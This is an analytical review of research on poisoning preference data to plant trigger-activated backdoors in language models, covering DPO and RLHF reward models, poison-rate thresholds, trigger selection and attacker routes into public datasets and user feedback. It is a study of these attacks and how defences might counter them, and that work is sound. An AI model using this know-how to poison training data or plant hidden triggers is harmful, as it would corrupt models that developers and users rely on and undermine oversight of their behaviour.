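A model trained with DPO can learn a poisoned preference without writing the poisoned answer. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied poisoned training data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. When models learned from this data by imitation, their backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger, at poison rates of 2% to 10%. With DPO, the backdoors worked on at most 30%, although the models had learned the poisoned preferences. Each result comes from a single training run.

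The paper suggests that DPO's relative objective may be responsible. DPO rewards a model for increasing the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and both probabilities can fall while this happens. Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and drops to 0.05%, while the honest answer drops from 10% to 0.1%. With β at 0.1, the margin in the DPO loss is

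0.1 × [ log(0.05/0.1) − log(0.1/10) ] = 0.1 × (−0.69 + 4.61) ≈ 0.39

The margin was zero before training, so the model has moved towards the attacker's preference. But it now writes the poisoned answer half as often, and most of the lost probability has gone to other answers.

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, by contrast, imitation failed to plant a general backdoor, but the goals were different. The BenchDoor models had to learn one simple response to the trigger, such as a particular label or a refusal. Rando and Tramèr wanted a harmful answer to any request, and each such answer has different content.

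### Poison rate and model size

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same two attacks on 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. In the first, the attacker wants a trigger to make the model mention a name such as Tesla or Starbucks, and rewrites the preferred answers in 3% of Anthropic's preference pairs to include that name. In the second, the attacker wants a trigger to make the answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, and flips the labels in 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for each quality.

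The first attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, the trigger raised the frequency of the planted mention by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. The effect also varied by name within a model. In Llama-2-7B, the rise was 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 31 points at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, the average rise was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion. The Yi models resisted the attack at both sizes. In the attack on answer quality, the largest of the 22 models had the largest average loss.

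These results fit with Rando and Tramèr's finding that 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at similar rates, though they compared only two models. The newer results also show that two models of similar size can differ far more in vulnerability than two models of different sizes within a family.

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and the name Tesla, their fitted equation is

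log f = 143.4r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poison rate, both written as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2.

| Poison rate | Predicted share of answers mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

The paper concludes from this relationship that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. The equation does not seem to support that for this example, since 0.5% poison doubles the frequency, but only to about one answer in 800, and most of the change comes between 3% and 5%.

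The linear trend can't continue for long, because a frequency cannot exceed 100%. For the same model and the name Trump, the fitted equation predicts 189% at a poison rate of 3%. That fit is the worst of the six in the paper, with an R² of 0.71 (1 is a perfect fit).

The trigger can matter more than model size or poison rate. The main experiments used an ordinary question as the trigger, and in Llama-3-8B it raised mentions of Tesla by less than 6 points. Other triggers raised them by more than 90 points at the same poison rate of 3%. Phrases that didn't fit the surrounding conversation tended to work best, but they would also be easier for a reviewer to spot.

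A trigger can also work in a form that never appeared in training. In one experiment, every prompt stated the current year, and the attack poisoned only the prompts dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts dated 2022 or 2023 and 27 for the poisoned years. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, though neither year appeared in this training. A developer who found and removed the exact triggers in the data might therefore miss others that also activate the backdoor.

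Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on answer quality with four alternatives to DPO, using Llama-2-7B. The average loss was 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, which tries to reduce overfitting. It was 29 with rDPO, which is designed for noisy labels but evidently protects less well against flips that always coincide with a trigger than against random mistakes.

### Different definitions of success

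The poison rates in these experiments don't measure the same achievement. The table lists the main results with the standard that each team applied.

| Attacker's goal | Training method | Poison rate | What counted as an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a trigger | PPO | 5% of labels, chosen at random | A visible drop in harmlessness scores, with no fixed cut-off |
| Longer answers | PPO | 3% of labels, selected | Longer answers than the clean model's on most prompts |
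| Mentions of a name | Best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% of pairs, added | Mentions in at least 10% of answers after three rounds |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | DPO | 0.5% of labels, selected | Harm similar to that from 4% random poison |
| Mentions of a name after a trigger | DPO | 3% of pairs, rewritten | The increase in mentions, with no fixed cut-off |

A poison rate can appear dangerous or not depending on the cut-off for a successful attack. In the first attack by Fu and colleagues, 3% poison would be enough for 16 of the 22 models if the cut-off were an average rise of 10 points, but for only five if it were 50 points.

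The attacks also required different amounts of control over the data. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators can usually only rank the answers they receive. If so, they could not add a trigger unless they also wrote the prompts, as they did for Anthropic.

### Routes into real training data

Researchers acted as the attacker in all of these experiments, so the results show what poisoned data can do, not how often anyone has tried to poison a commercial model. The researchers do identify some ways an attacker could get poisoned data into training. Developers often train on public preference datasets to save money, and the Stanford dataset takes its preferences from votes on Reddit, where anybody can open an account. An attacker can influence the labels by voting and can also supply the texts by posting.

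Rando and Tramèr raise the possibility that developers will automatically train on feedback from the users of their chat products. That would give untrusted people control of both the prompt and the rating, which the attack requires. Supplying 5% of the ratings on a popular service would take an enormous number of ratings, but an attacker could reach that share with far fewer accounts if the developer trained a separate model for one subject or language, because its pool of ratings would be much smaller.

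## Why aiming at a small target lowers the threshold

An attacker who wants to reverse a reward model's rankings on one kind of prompt only has to outweigh the honest labels on those prompts. If such prompts account for 1% of the dataset's labels, false labels amounting to 0.5% of the dataset can be enough, though that is still half of the labels on those prompts.

### Counting the labels inside the target

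Let q be the share of all training pairs that are honest and lie in the target region, the part of the input space the attacker cares about. Let p be the chance that an honest label there is correct. The attacker controls a further share ε, places all of those pairs in the region and labels them all wrongly. Correct labels in the region then make up qp of the dataset, and wrong labels there make up q(1 − p) + ε.

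A model that is free to fit this region separately from everything else will match its margin there to the ratio of the two:

margin = log [ qp / (q(1 − p) + ε) ]

The margin turns negative, and the model's judgement reverses, when

ε > q(2p − 1)

With q = 1% and p = 75%, the threshold is 0.5% of the dataset. Poisoned data then makes up 0.5/1.5, or one third, of the data within the region. In general, this local contamination rate at the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p), which is close to zero when honest labels are almost evenly split and reaches one half when they are unanimous.

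The same formula covers an attacker who wants to reverse everything. The region is then the whole dataset, so q = 1 − ε, and the threshold is one third for p = 75% and one half for unanimous labels. The same learning method can therefore tolerate almost half of its data being poisoned when the attacker wants to reverse everything, but only half a percent when the target is small.

These figures assume that the attacker adds pairs. A label flip also removes an honest label, so it counts twice. If honest labels in the region originally made up a share Q of the dataset, the attacker needs to flip a share Q(2p − 1)/2 of the dataset, which is 0.25% in the example. For a single pair of items with a 75% majority, the same formula gives the 25% margin found earlier.

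A realistic value for p is 75%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which is how often two people would agree if each were right about 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public data are noisy, which would make p about 61%. The table shows how much poison the attacker has to add in each case, as a share of all training pairs.

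| Honest pairs in the region (q) | p = 61% | p = 75% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.022% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average value of p can be misleading because annotators disagree more about ambiguous prompts than clear ones. The threshold is lowest on topics that annotators rarely label and often disagree about.

The last row is for an invented trigger, which appears in no honest prompt. A developer worried about a thinly covered topic can raise q by collecting more honest labels on it, but can't do this for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

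### What the formula leaves out

Even when the threshold is zero, one false label may not be enough. No honest labels opposed Rando and Tramèr's trigger, yet poisoning 0.5% of the labels reversed only about two thirds of the 7B model's judgements, and reversing nearly all of them took 5%. The formula assumes the model fits the region perfectly and independently of other regions. A real model starts out treating a triggered prompt much like the same prompt without the trigger, and training may stop before it has fully learned the difference. Regularization, which penalises large changes to the model, also makes the attack harder, even when no honest labels oppose it.

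In a finite dataset, the threshold also depends on chance. In a dataset of 42,500 pairs, a region with q = 1% holds 425 honest labels. At p = 75%, labels for the right answer outnumber labels for the wrong one by about 212 on average, with a standard deviation of 18, so the formula is a good approximation. A region with ten honest labels is much less predictable. In about 8% of such regions, the honest labels alone are tied or favour the wrong answer, and an attacker who could see the labels would look for those regions.

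The most important assumption is that the model can treat the region separately. That assumption failed when Wenbin Wu flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest margins. Every label in that group was then false, so a model that could treat the group separately would have reversed its judgement there, but most of the reward signal survived. The network can't recognise a large margin in the input as it could a topic or a word, so the false labels competed with honest labels on other pairs that shared the same features. When Wu instead flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of pairs.

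### Why the average hides the damage

If the attack succeeds completely, accuracy inside the region drops from p to 1 − p. When the region makes up a share q of the test set, overall accuracy drops by q(2p − 1), which is the same expression as the threshold. With q = 1% and p = 75%, half a percent of poison lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point. For an invented trigger, q is zero, so overall accuracy doesn't drop.

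That is too small to notice in most evaluations. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point takes about 31,000 test pairs, and a developer would still need a clean model to compare against.

### Random errors and aimed ones

Random flips spread over the whole dataset. If 0.5% of all labels are flipped at random and 1% of the pairs are in the target region, only 0.005% of the dataset is both flipped and in the region. To flip enough labels there, a random attack has to flip the same share of labels everywhere else. It doesn't erase the majority in any region until half of all labels are flipped, whereas the aimed attack in the example needs to flip only 0.25%, or 1/200 as many.

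Controlled experiments also show that reward models tolerate large amounts of random noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four preference datasets and found that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were flipped. The models became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%, as expected when majorities shrink. On the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 30% of labels even improved calibration, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

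Wu's DeBERTa model stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels flipped at random, and fell to chance only at 50%. Its individual judgements were less stable. With 10% of labels flipped, the model changed its preference on 11% of pairs, but accuracy fell by less than a point because the changes in each direction mostly cancelled out. The noisier models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 with half the labels flipped.

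*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. A random label is still right about half the time, so randomising 50% of labels is roughly like flipping 25%. The reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with 25% of labels randomised, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532, close to chance, with 100%. Its safety score stayed at 0.743 or higher in every test except the one with fully random labels. Shi and colleagues chose which labels to flip, and a poison rate of 5% lowered their smaller model's safety score to 0.718. The comparison is rough because the models and training data differ, but a few chosen flips seem to have done at least as much damage as randomising half the labels.

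Even so, Shi and colleagues' models preferred the safer answer in most comparisons. If the formula applied exactly, that result with 5% of the dataset's labels flipped would mean that right labels about safety had outnumbered wrong ones by more than 10% of the whole dataset before the attack.

Errors can concentrate on certain pairs even without an attacker. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the pair, and found that the accuracy of DPO and SimPO, a related method, fell rapidly as the flip rate rose. A dataset with a moderate average error rate can include a group of pairs whose labels are mostly wrong. If annotators mislabel 60% of one third of the pairs and none of the others, the average error rate is only 20%. The tolerance of 30–40% applies to evenly spread errors, so a developer can't assume that it holds for human errors.

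### Promoting one item in a fixed list

Aiming at a small target lowers the threshold even for methods with no neural network. HodgeRank, a standard ranking method, uses least squares to choose the scores whose differences best match the observed winning margins. If every pair of items receives the same number of votes, each item's score is its average margin against all the others.

Each of n items appears in only 2/n of the pairs. Suppose there are 100 items, and the best wins 75% of its votes while the worst wins 25%. To move the worst item to first place, an attacker has to raise its share to about 75%, which means flipping half of the votes in its comparisons. Those comparisons hold 2% of all votes, so the attacker needs to flip about 1% of the total. With 1,000 items, the attacker needs about 0.1%. Asking more voters doesn't raise these percentages, because the required number of flips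 grows in proportion to the number of votes.

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* studies this goal and proves that an attacker with complete information can make both HodgeRank and Rank Centrality output the target ranking. In its experiments, the chosen candidate came first even when the attacker had incomplete information. A separate complexity model addresses how efficiently the attacker can reach the target.

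That attacker edits votes after they have been cast, which is often impossible in an election or a sports league. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who can only add false comparisons while data is still being collected, and who sees only the comparisons collected so far. They prove that their attack strategies become optimal in the long run for an attacker with complete knowledge, and they report successful manipulation of both ranking methods.

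They also analyse a ranker who keeps only a random sample of the incoming comparisons. Sampling doesn't remove the threat, because it leaves the proportion of false comparisons about the same.

An attacker who inserts votes needs more of them than one who flips existing votes. In the example with 100 items, the attacker would have to add about two false votes for every honest vote on the worst item, which comes to roughly 4% of the original dataset. This is still far below half, and the share again shrinks as the list grows.

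### The fewest added pairs

The number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs for a chosen outcome is easier to calculate when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who adds pairs to an honest dataset until the trained model behaves almost exactly as the attacker wants. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the data and the training, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the attacker can find two responses whose features differ in any way required. The last assumption is generous for language, where there may be no pair of sensible answers with the required difference.

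Their proof balances opposing pulls. If the reward weights were already at the attacker's target, the honest pairs would still pull them away, and the added pairs have to cancel that pull. An added pair with margin x pulls towards the target with strength

x / (1 + exp(x))

A pair's pull in the target direction is at most about 0.278, reached at a margin of about 1.28. A pair with no margin gives no pull, and a pair with a very large margin gives little because the model has already learned it. The attacker can therefore reach the target with pairs at the 1.28 margin, and the number needed is the total opposing pull divided by 0.278, rounded up.

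Doubling the honest dataset roughly doubles the opposing pull, and the upper bounds that Nika and colleagues derive grow with it. The constant of proportionality depends on the target. A target that conflicts with few honest pairs faces little opposition, which is the effect of a small q.

These results give an upper bound, which shows how many added pairs are enough for an attack, but fewer might also work. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* therefore overstates the results when it describes them as showing that an attacker needs to add a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset.

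The lower bound in Nika and colleagues' paper applies to DPO and subtracts the size of the honest dataset, so it becomes weaker as the dataset grows. Ignoring the tolerance, it is roughly

λ × (distance from the starting model to the target)² / 0.278 − number of honest pairs

where λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the model's parameters. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the first term is about 360. For a dataset of 42,500 pairs the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues point out this limitation themselves. It also affects their conclusion that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model, since the comparison uses the same bound.

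With no honest data, the attacker has only the penalty to overcome, so the bound is tight and the attack needs about 360 pairs. An invented trigger could create much the same situation in a large dataset if the features that represent it appear in no honest pair. The attacker would then need a fixed number of pairs rather than a fixed share of the dataset. But if the developer averages the loss over all pairs and keeps the penalty constant, the required number grows with the dataset.

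### The fewest flipped labels

An attacker who can only flip labels has less freedom, because the responses are already in the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a lower bound for a simplified DPO model whose preferences depend on fixed features. Let G be the length of the honest data's gradient at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest labels oppose it. One flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, where β is the usual DPO setting, so an exact attack needs at least

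G / (2β)

flips. An attacker who accepts an approximate result needs slightly fewer.

Suppose the target region has a feature that no pair outside it shares, and every pair in the region has the same feature difference. At a margin of zero, each honest label's pull is half the effect of flipping one label. The flips therefore cancel the honest labels' net pull when they make up Q(2p − 1)/2 of the dataset, the same number the simple count gives. The local formula is thus a special case of the gradient calculation, which also covers regions that share features.

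The number of flips also depends on whether they push in similar directions. The paper proves that K flips cannot succeed exactly if

G² > B² × [ K + μK(K − 1) ]

where B is the largest effect of any single flip and μ is the greatest similarity between two flips' directions, from 0 to 1. Suppose G is ten times B. If all the flips push in unrelated directions, the attacker needs at least 100. With μ = 0.2 the minimum falls to 21, and if the directions can coincide it falls to 10. These are limits on what could work, and a suitable set of flips may not exist even above them.

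When responses repeat, as in the dataset Wu and colleagues attacked, an attacker can choose among many flips with similar effects. By the simple count, their 90 or so flips would overturn a unanimous preference in a group of up to 180 comparisons.

The paper's experiments are small. Those on the Stanford preference data used subsets of 50 and 401 comparisons, with 7 and 10 flips. The researchers built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. The tests show that the calculation works for this simplified model but don't give a poison rate for a full language model.

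*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* examines whether an attacker who already has a working set of flips could get the same effect with fewer. With N comparisons and n fixed features, training depends on the labels only through n weighted sums. When N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels give the same sums and so the same reward model. The paper derives lower and upper bounds on the size of the smallest set of flips that works. On synthetic data, the bounds were within a factor of three or four of each other, and the attacker could use fewer flips once N was about five times n.

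These bounds assume that the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, whereas a real label can only be flipped or left alone. They also assume perfect training. To test whether the reduction holds in practice, the researchers started from Wang and colleagues' attack for making answers longer, with 5% of labels flipped, and trained three models with DPO.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips | Resulting poison rate |
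|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 160,800 | 20–30% | 3.5–4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% | 4.3–4.6% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None | 5% |

The reduction in poisoned data grew with the size of the dataset, as the theory predicts. However, on Anthropic's data, some of that reduction came from accepting a weaker effect. The attack that used less poisoned data made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 27% longer than the clean model's, while the attack that used more made them 55% longer.

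The reduction in poisoned data from removing redundant flips is also modest compared with the difference between 5% and 0.5%. The choice of target matters much more. A model-wide tendency towards longer answers conflicts with honest labels throughout the dataset.

If the features are fixed, having more of them raises the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to reach a given target, because the attacker has to match more sums. If training can also change the features, the minimum can fall again. In the worst case, the network combines the features into the single direction the attacker needs, though the researchers consider this too pessimistic a description of real training.

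### When the attacker knows the test question

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies the narrowest possible target, a single test input. The attacker sees the training set and the test input, then replaces a share η of the training examples to make the learner get that input wrong. The task is ordinary classification with two labels, and error is the share of test inputs on which such an attack would succeed.

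The answer depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible combination. If some available model is always right on honest data, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to

d × η

The factor d can arise when the data contains d rare inputs, each making up a share η of it, and the label of one gives no information about the labels of the others. An attacker who can replace a share η of the data can replace every example of whichever input comes up in the test. All d inputs are therefore vulnerable, even under a defence that protects the average input, and together they make up dη of the test questions.

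Human preferences are noisy, so no model matches every honest label. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that with noisy labels the unavoidable extra error is proportional to √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. At η = 0.5% and d = 10, √(dη) is 22%, compared with 5% for dη, the rate without noise. The theorems leave out constants, so these numbers show only how much faster the damage can grow when labels are noisy.

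Chornomaz and colleagues explain the square root with a biased coin. A learner sees many tosses and predicts the next one, while an attacker can shift the coin's apparent bias by η. With η = 1%, a good learner should almost always predict tails if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, and almost always predict heads if it does so 60% of the time. The learner's chance of predicting heads must therefore rise from near zero to near one over those 20 points. The attacker can move the apparent bias across a two-point window, and ten such windows cover the range, so in at least one of them that chance must rise by about ten percentage points, which is √η. The attacker picks a coin from that window.

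For several coins, the argument uses the local contamination rate, which is the share of one coin's tosses that the attacker corrupts. If d coins are equally common, each accounts for 1/d of the tosses, so an attacker who can corrupt a share η of all tosses can corrupt a share ηd of one coin's tosses by targeting only that coin. Chornomaz and colleagues found that the simple version of this argument can fail when the coins' biases are related, because the learner can use the other coins to work out the bias of the one under attack. Their proof avoids this problem by drawing each bias independently at random. Real prompts are related, so honest labels on prompts outside the target may give a reward model some protection that isn't included in the local formula.

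A learner also has to use randomness to reach the best rate with noisy labels. Consider a majority vote over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who can change 1% of the tosses can choose the winner about 95% of the time. The attacker knows the answer to the test question and makes the vote favour the wrong one. This raises the error from 50%, the lowest possible for a fair coin, to about 95%. Hanneke and colleagues prove that such an attack can force any deterministic learner to at least double the lowest possible error. A randomised learner whose chance of predicting heads rises gradually with the number of heads is much harder to push from one answer to the other.

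These theorems apply to the best possible learner and the worst possible data, while a preference attacker faces a particular network and dataset. The attacker in the theorems also knows the exact test question. Hanneke and colleagues mention a more general attack, the subpopulation attack, in which the attacker knows only which group of inputs the question will come from. Inputs that share a topic or a trigger are such a group.

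### The narrow-topic attack

Rando and Tramèr's results seem to contradict the idea that a smaller target needs less poison. With 0.5% of labels poisoned, their single-topic attack on the reward model did worse than the random one. At 1%, the single-topic attack did better, reducing triggered accuracy to 36.3%, compared with 42.3% for the random attack.

The local formula doesn't predict an advantage for the narrow attack here, because aiming helps by leaving fewer honest labels to outweigh, and the trigger had already left none in either attack. Restricting the topic could, however, make the examples less varied, and 212 similar examples may be too few to teach the model that the trigger applies to every topic.

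Most of the test score also came from topics that the narrow attack had never poisoned, so it mostly measured the attack's effect outside its target. A score on the target topic alone would show whether concentrating the poison helped there. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference at 0.5% may also be chance.

So this experiment neither refutes nor supports the explanation. A better test would keep the trigger and add honestly labeled pairs that also contain it. If honest labels are right 75% of the time, each 1% of the dataset added as such pairs should raise the poison needed by about 0.5% of the dataset. A much smaller increase would mean something other than the number of opposing labels sets the threshold.

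## Why spare model capacity lowers the threshold

The number of labels inside a target explains a low threshold only if the model can treat the target differently from everything else. For a backdoor, the model has to prefer the better response on ordinary prompts and the worse one when the trigger is present. Some reward functions can't represent both preferences, however much poisoned data the attacker supplies.

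### What a backdoor has to change

Rando and Tramèr write these two rules as inequalities between the rewards of a harmless and a harmful response. A reward function with three terms can satisfy both:

r(x, y) = a × q(x, y) + b × t(x) + c × t(x) × q(x, y)

Here q is the quality of response y as an answer to prompt x, ignoring the trigger, and t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, which is

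r(x, A) − r(x, B) = [a + c × t(x)] × [q(x, A) − q(x, B)]

The term with b cancels because it depends only on the prompt, so an attacker could make b very large without changing any choice. To reverse the choices, the attacker must push c, the interaction between the trigger and the quality of the response, below −a.

Suppose the two responses in every pair differ in quality by 1, and honest annotators choose the better one 75% of the time. On clean data, the best value of a is log(75/25), or 1.10. An attacker then adds the trigger to a random 0.5% of the pairs and flips their labels.

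A model with no interaction term must use the same a for every prompt, with or without the trigger. Correct labels now make up 74.75% of the total, so a falls from 1.10 to 1.09. To reverse the model's judgement on triggered prompts, the attacker would have to flip more than half of all the labels, which would reverse it on ordinary prompts too.

If the model has the interaction term, the honest labels determine a and the poisoned labels determine c. The best fit is a = 1.10 and c = −2.20, which gives a margin of −1.10 on triggered prompts. This fit is the same whether the attacker poisons 5% of the labels or 0.005%. The extra parameter therefore lowers the threshold from half the labels to almost none, provided that training reaches the best fit.

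A Bradley–Terry model of fixed items has no such parameter, because each tennis player or kind of sushi has one score for all its comparisons. An analyst could create the same weakness by fitting a separate set of scores for each day. Anyone who supplied all of one day's comparisons would then control that day's scores without changing those for other days.

A neural reward model takes the prompt and the response together as input, so it can learn interactions between them. Rando and Tramèr's 7B model evidently learned one, because poisoning 5% of the labels reversed nearly all its judgements on triggered pairs. Attacks without a trigger may not need an interaction. For example, a preference for longer answers requires only a weight on length, which a simple linear model can also have.

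### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analysed this kind of spare capacity in two-label classifiers. In one of their examples, an attacker adds a small mark to spam messages, labels them as legitimate and inserts them into a spam filter's training data. The attack succeeds if the filter lets nearly all marked spam through and stays accurate on unmarked mail.

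They call a set of inputs irrelevant if it has zero probability in honest data. Their measure, memorization capacity, is the largest number k of separate irrelevant sets that the available models can label in all 2ᵏ ways while still labeling honest data correctly with probability 1. Choosing one input from each set gives k inputs that the models can label in every combination, so the memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension.

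Manoj and Blum prove two main results about it, counting only the sets that the attacker's possible triggers can produce:

- If the capacity is at least 1, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.
- If the capacity is 0, no attack can succeed by their definition.

The second proof assumes that an attack works and considers whether the triggered inputs ever occur in honest data. If they do, a model that mislabels them makes errors on honest data, and by definition those errors can't persist in a successful attack. If they don't, the triggered inputs form an irrelevant set that the models can label either way, so the capacity wasn't 0.

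If a linear classifier has d weights but the honest data vary in only s dimensions, its spare capacity is at least d − s. Suppose a spam filter adds up three weighted features and blocks a message if the total is positive. The third feature is always zero in ordinary mail, so changing its weight doesn't affect the totals for that mail. If those totals lie between −3 and 3 and the attacker's mark sets the third feature to 1, a weight of −6 brings every marked message to between −9 and −3, and the filter lets it through.

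Manoj and Blum prove that a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger with high probability when d is large enough compared with s, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused.

In the spam filter, the trigger adds the same amount to every total, and a change like that cancels in a reward model. But the three-term reward function also fits the framework if each input is a pair of responses. Two numbers describe each pair, the difference in quality and that difference multiplied by t. The second number is zero for every honest pair, which leaves one spare dimension, whose weight is c. The capacity for this trigger is 1 with the interaction term and 0 without it.

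Models can have spare capacity even when honest data cover every region. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model may switch its label a limited number of times along that line. If the true label switches once and the model may switch nine times, the model has eight spare switches. Isolating a single point takes two, so the capacity is at least four. By contrast, a linear classifier whose honest data fill a solid region has no spare capacity, because any tilt of its boundary would mislabel some of those data.

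### Enough poison at a vanishing rate

When the capacity is at least 1, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is proportional to

(1/e) × [ VC dimension + log(1/δ) ]

where e is the error the attacker will accept on triggered inputs and δ is the chance that the attack fails. The amount of honest data doesn't appear. With a VC dimension of 20, an accepted error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 230 examples if the unstated constant is 1. Those 230 would be 2.2% of the training data alongside 10,000 honest examples, but only 0.02% alongside a million.

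More honest data doesn't dilute the attack because the theorem assumes that the learner fits every training example exactly. Honest examples never contain the trigger, so none of them contradicts the poisoned ones. The same was true of the invented trigger in the local count, where no honest labels contradicted the attacker's. Here the model must also have enough memorization capacity to fit both the honest and the poisoned examples.

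Larger classes of models tend to have a higher VC dimension, which increases the number of examples needed for the guarantee, so the formula doesn't imply that an attack needs fewer examples when there is more spare capacity. The theorems show that the attack is impossible with zero spare capacity and that a fixed number of examples is enough with any positive amount.

The formula also can't predict the 212 false labels that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward models. A network with billions of parameters has such a large VC dimension that the guarantee would require vastly more false labels. In discussing backdoor detection, Manoj and Blum caution that arguments based on VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalise.

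### What changes with noisy preferences

The theorems assume that some available model labels all honest data correctly. No model can do this for preference data, because annotators disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. A large enough network can fit every training label, as the network trained on product reviews did, but it also memorises the annotators' mistakes. Zero training error on noisy labels doesn't guarantee low error on new data, so the proof no longer works.

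A developer may also stop training before the model fits every label. The result then depends on how strongly the honest and poisoned examples influence the parameters they share, an effect not covered by the exact-fit assumption. A cap on the size of the weights can also prevent an exact fit.

The impossibility result is also limited to attackers who must keep the error on honest data as close to zero as the developer's data allow. If one honest prompt in a thousand happened to contain the trigger, an attack that reversed the preferences on all those prompts would fail by this definition, although it would barely affect ordinary accuracy and a real attacker would accept that loss.

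A model can also fit the poisoned pairs without acquiring a working backdoor. In the BenchDoor experiments, the models that Wu and colleagues trained with DPO ranked the attacker's response higher in nearly all the poisoned training pairs but seldom produced it on new prompts. Measuring how well a model fits its poisoned data can therefore greatly overstate the damage.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

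The three-term function also shows when the number of poisoned pairs should matter and when their share should. Suppose a has already settled at 1.10 and c starts at zero. Honest pairs have t = 0, so they don't change c. In one pass through the data with plain gradient descent, each poisoned pair moves c once, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

If that push is at most 0.01 per pair and the flipped labels favour the worse response 75% of the time, it takes about 300 poisoned pairs to bring a + c down to zero. The number is the same whether the dataset contains 10,000 honest pairs or a million. Doubling the learning rate halves the number to about 150.

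A penalty on large parameters changes the answer. Suppose the developer averages the loss over all pairs, adds (λ/2) × c² and trains until c stops moving. At the point of reversal, the poisoned pairs' pull balances the penalty when

poison rate × 0.25 = λ × 1.10

With λ = 0.001, the threshold is 0.44% of pairs, which is 44 out of 10,000 or 4,400 out of a million. The threshold is a share of the dataset here because the penalty pulls c back towards zero at every step, and a larger dataset needs more steps.

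The largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data comes from pretraining, where a language model first learns from large amounts of ordinary text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and trained each configuration three times.

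The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Larger models also received more clean text in this experiment. The extra text could have weakened the poison while the larger models learned it from fewer examples, so the two effects might have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. For each size, the results were similar across this fourfold range of clean data.

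They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time once the training set contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for another fine-tuning backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

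The required number depends on the learning rate, however. On the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number from 90 to 20. The simple calculation predicts the direction of this effect but overestimates its size.

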